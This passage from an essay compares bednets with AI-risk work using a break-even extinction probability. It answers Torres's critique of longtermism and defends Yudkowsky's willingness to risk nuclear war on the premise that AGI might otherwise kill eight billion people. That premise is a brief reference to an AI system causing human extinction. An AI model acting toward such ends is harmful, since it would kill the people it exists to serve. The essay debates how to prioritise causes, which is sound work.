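| 1% | 0.08 | About three times as good |
| 10% | 0.8 | 32 times as good |

The two causes break even at a risk of about 0.3%. Below that, someone who cares only about saving as many living people as possible should buy bednets, and could justify working on AI instead only by counting future people, digital or not. Above it, saving living people is reason enough to work on AI. The 1% assumption is a guess, and changing it would move the break-even point, but the calculation doesn't depend on any view about uploading.

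Torres's comments to Robinson fit the first case. Torres said that the longtermist argument for putting extinction ahead of global poverty rests partly on the view that it would be a catastrophe if future people, including digital people, were never born. This claim about priorities is correct for a longtermist who thinks the risk from AI is very small, but it doesn't apply to someone who thinks the risk is 10%.

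It applies even less to Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is far higher than that. Torres attributes Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to his hopes for space, and Yudkowsky's remark about the stars does show that those hopes matter to him. But he could support the same policy even if he counted only people alive today. If AGI would otherwise kill eight billion people, even a high risk of a war that killed seven billion would be the lesser danger. Brennan also points out that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, without any interest in digital people.

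Torres's own opposition to superintelligence doesn't depend on the value of unborn people either.
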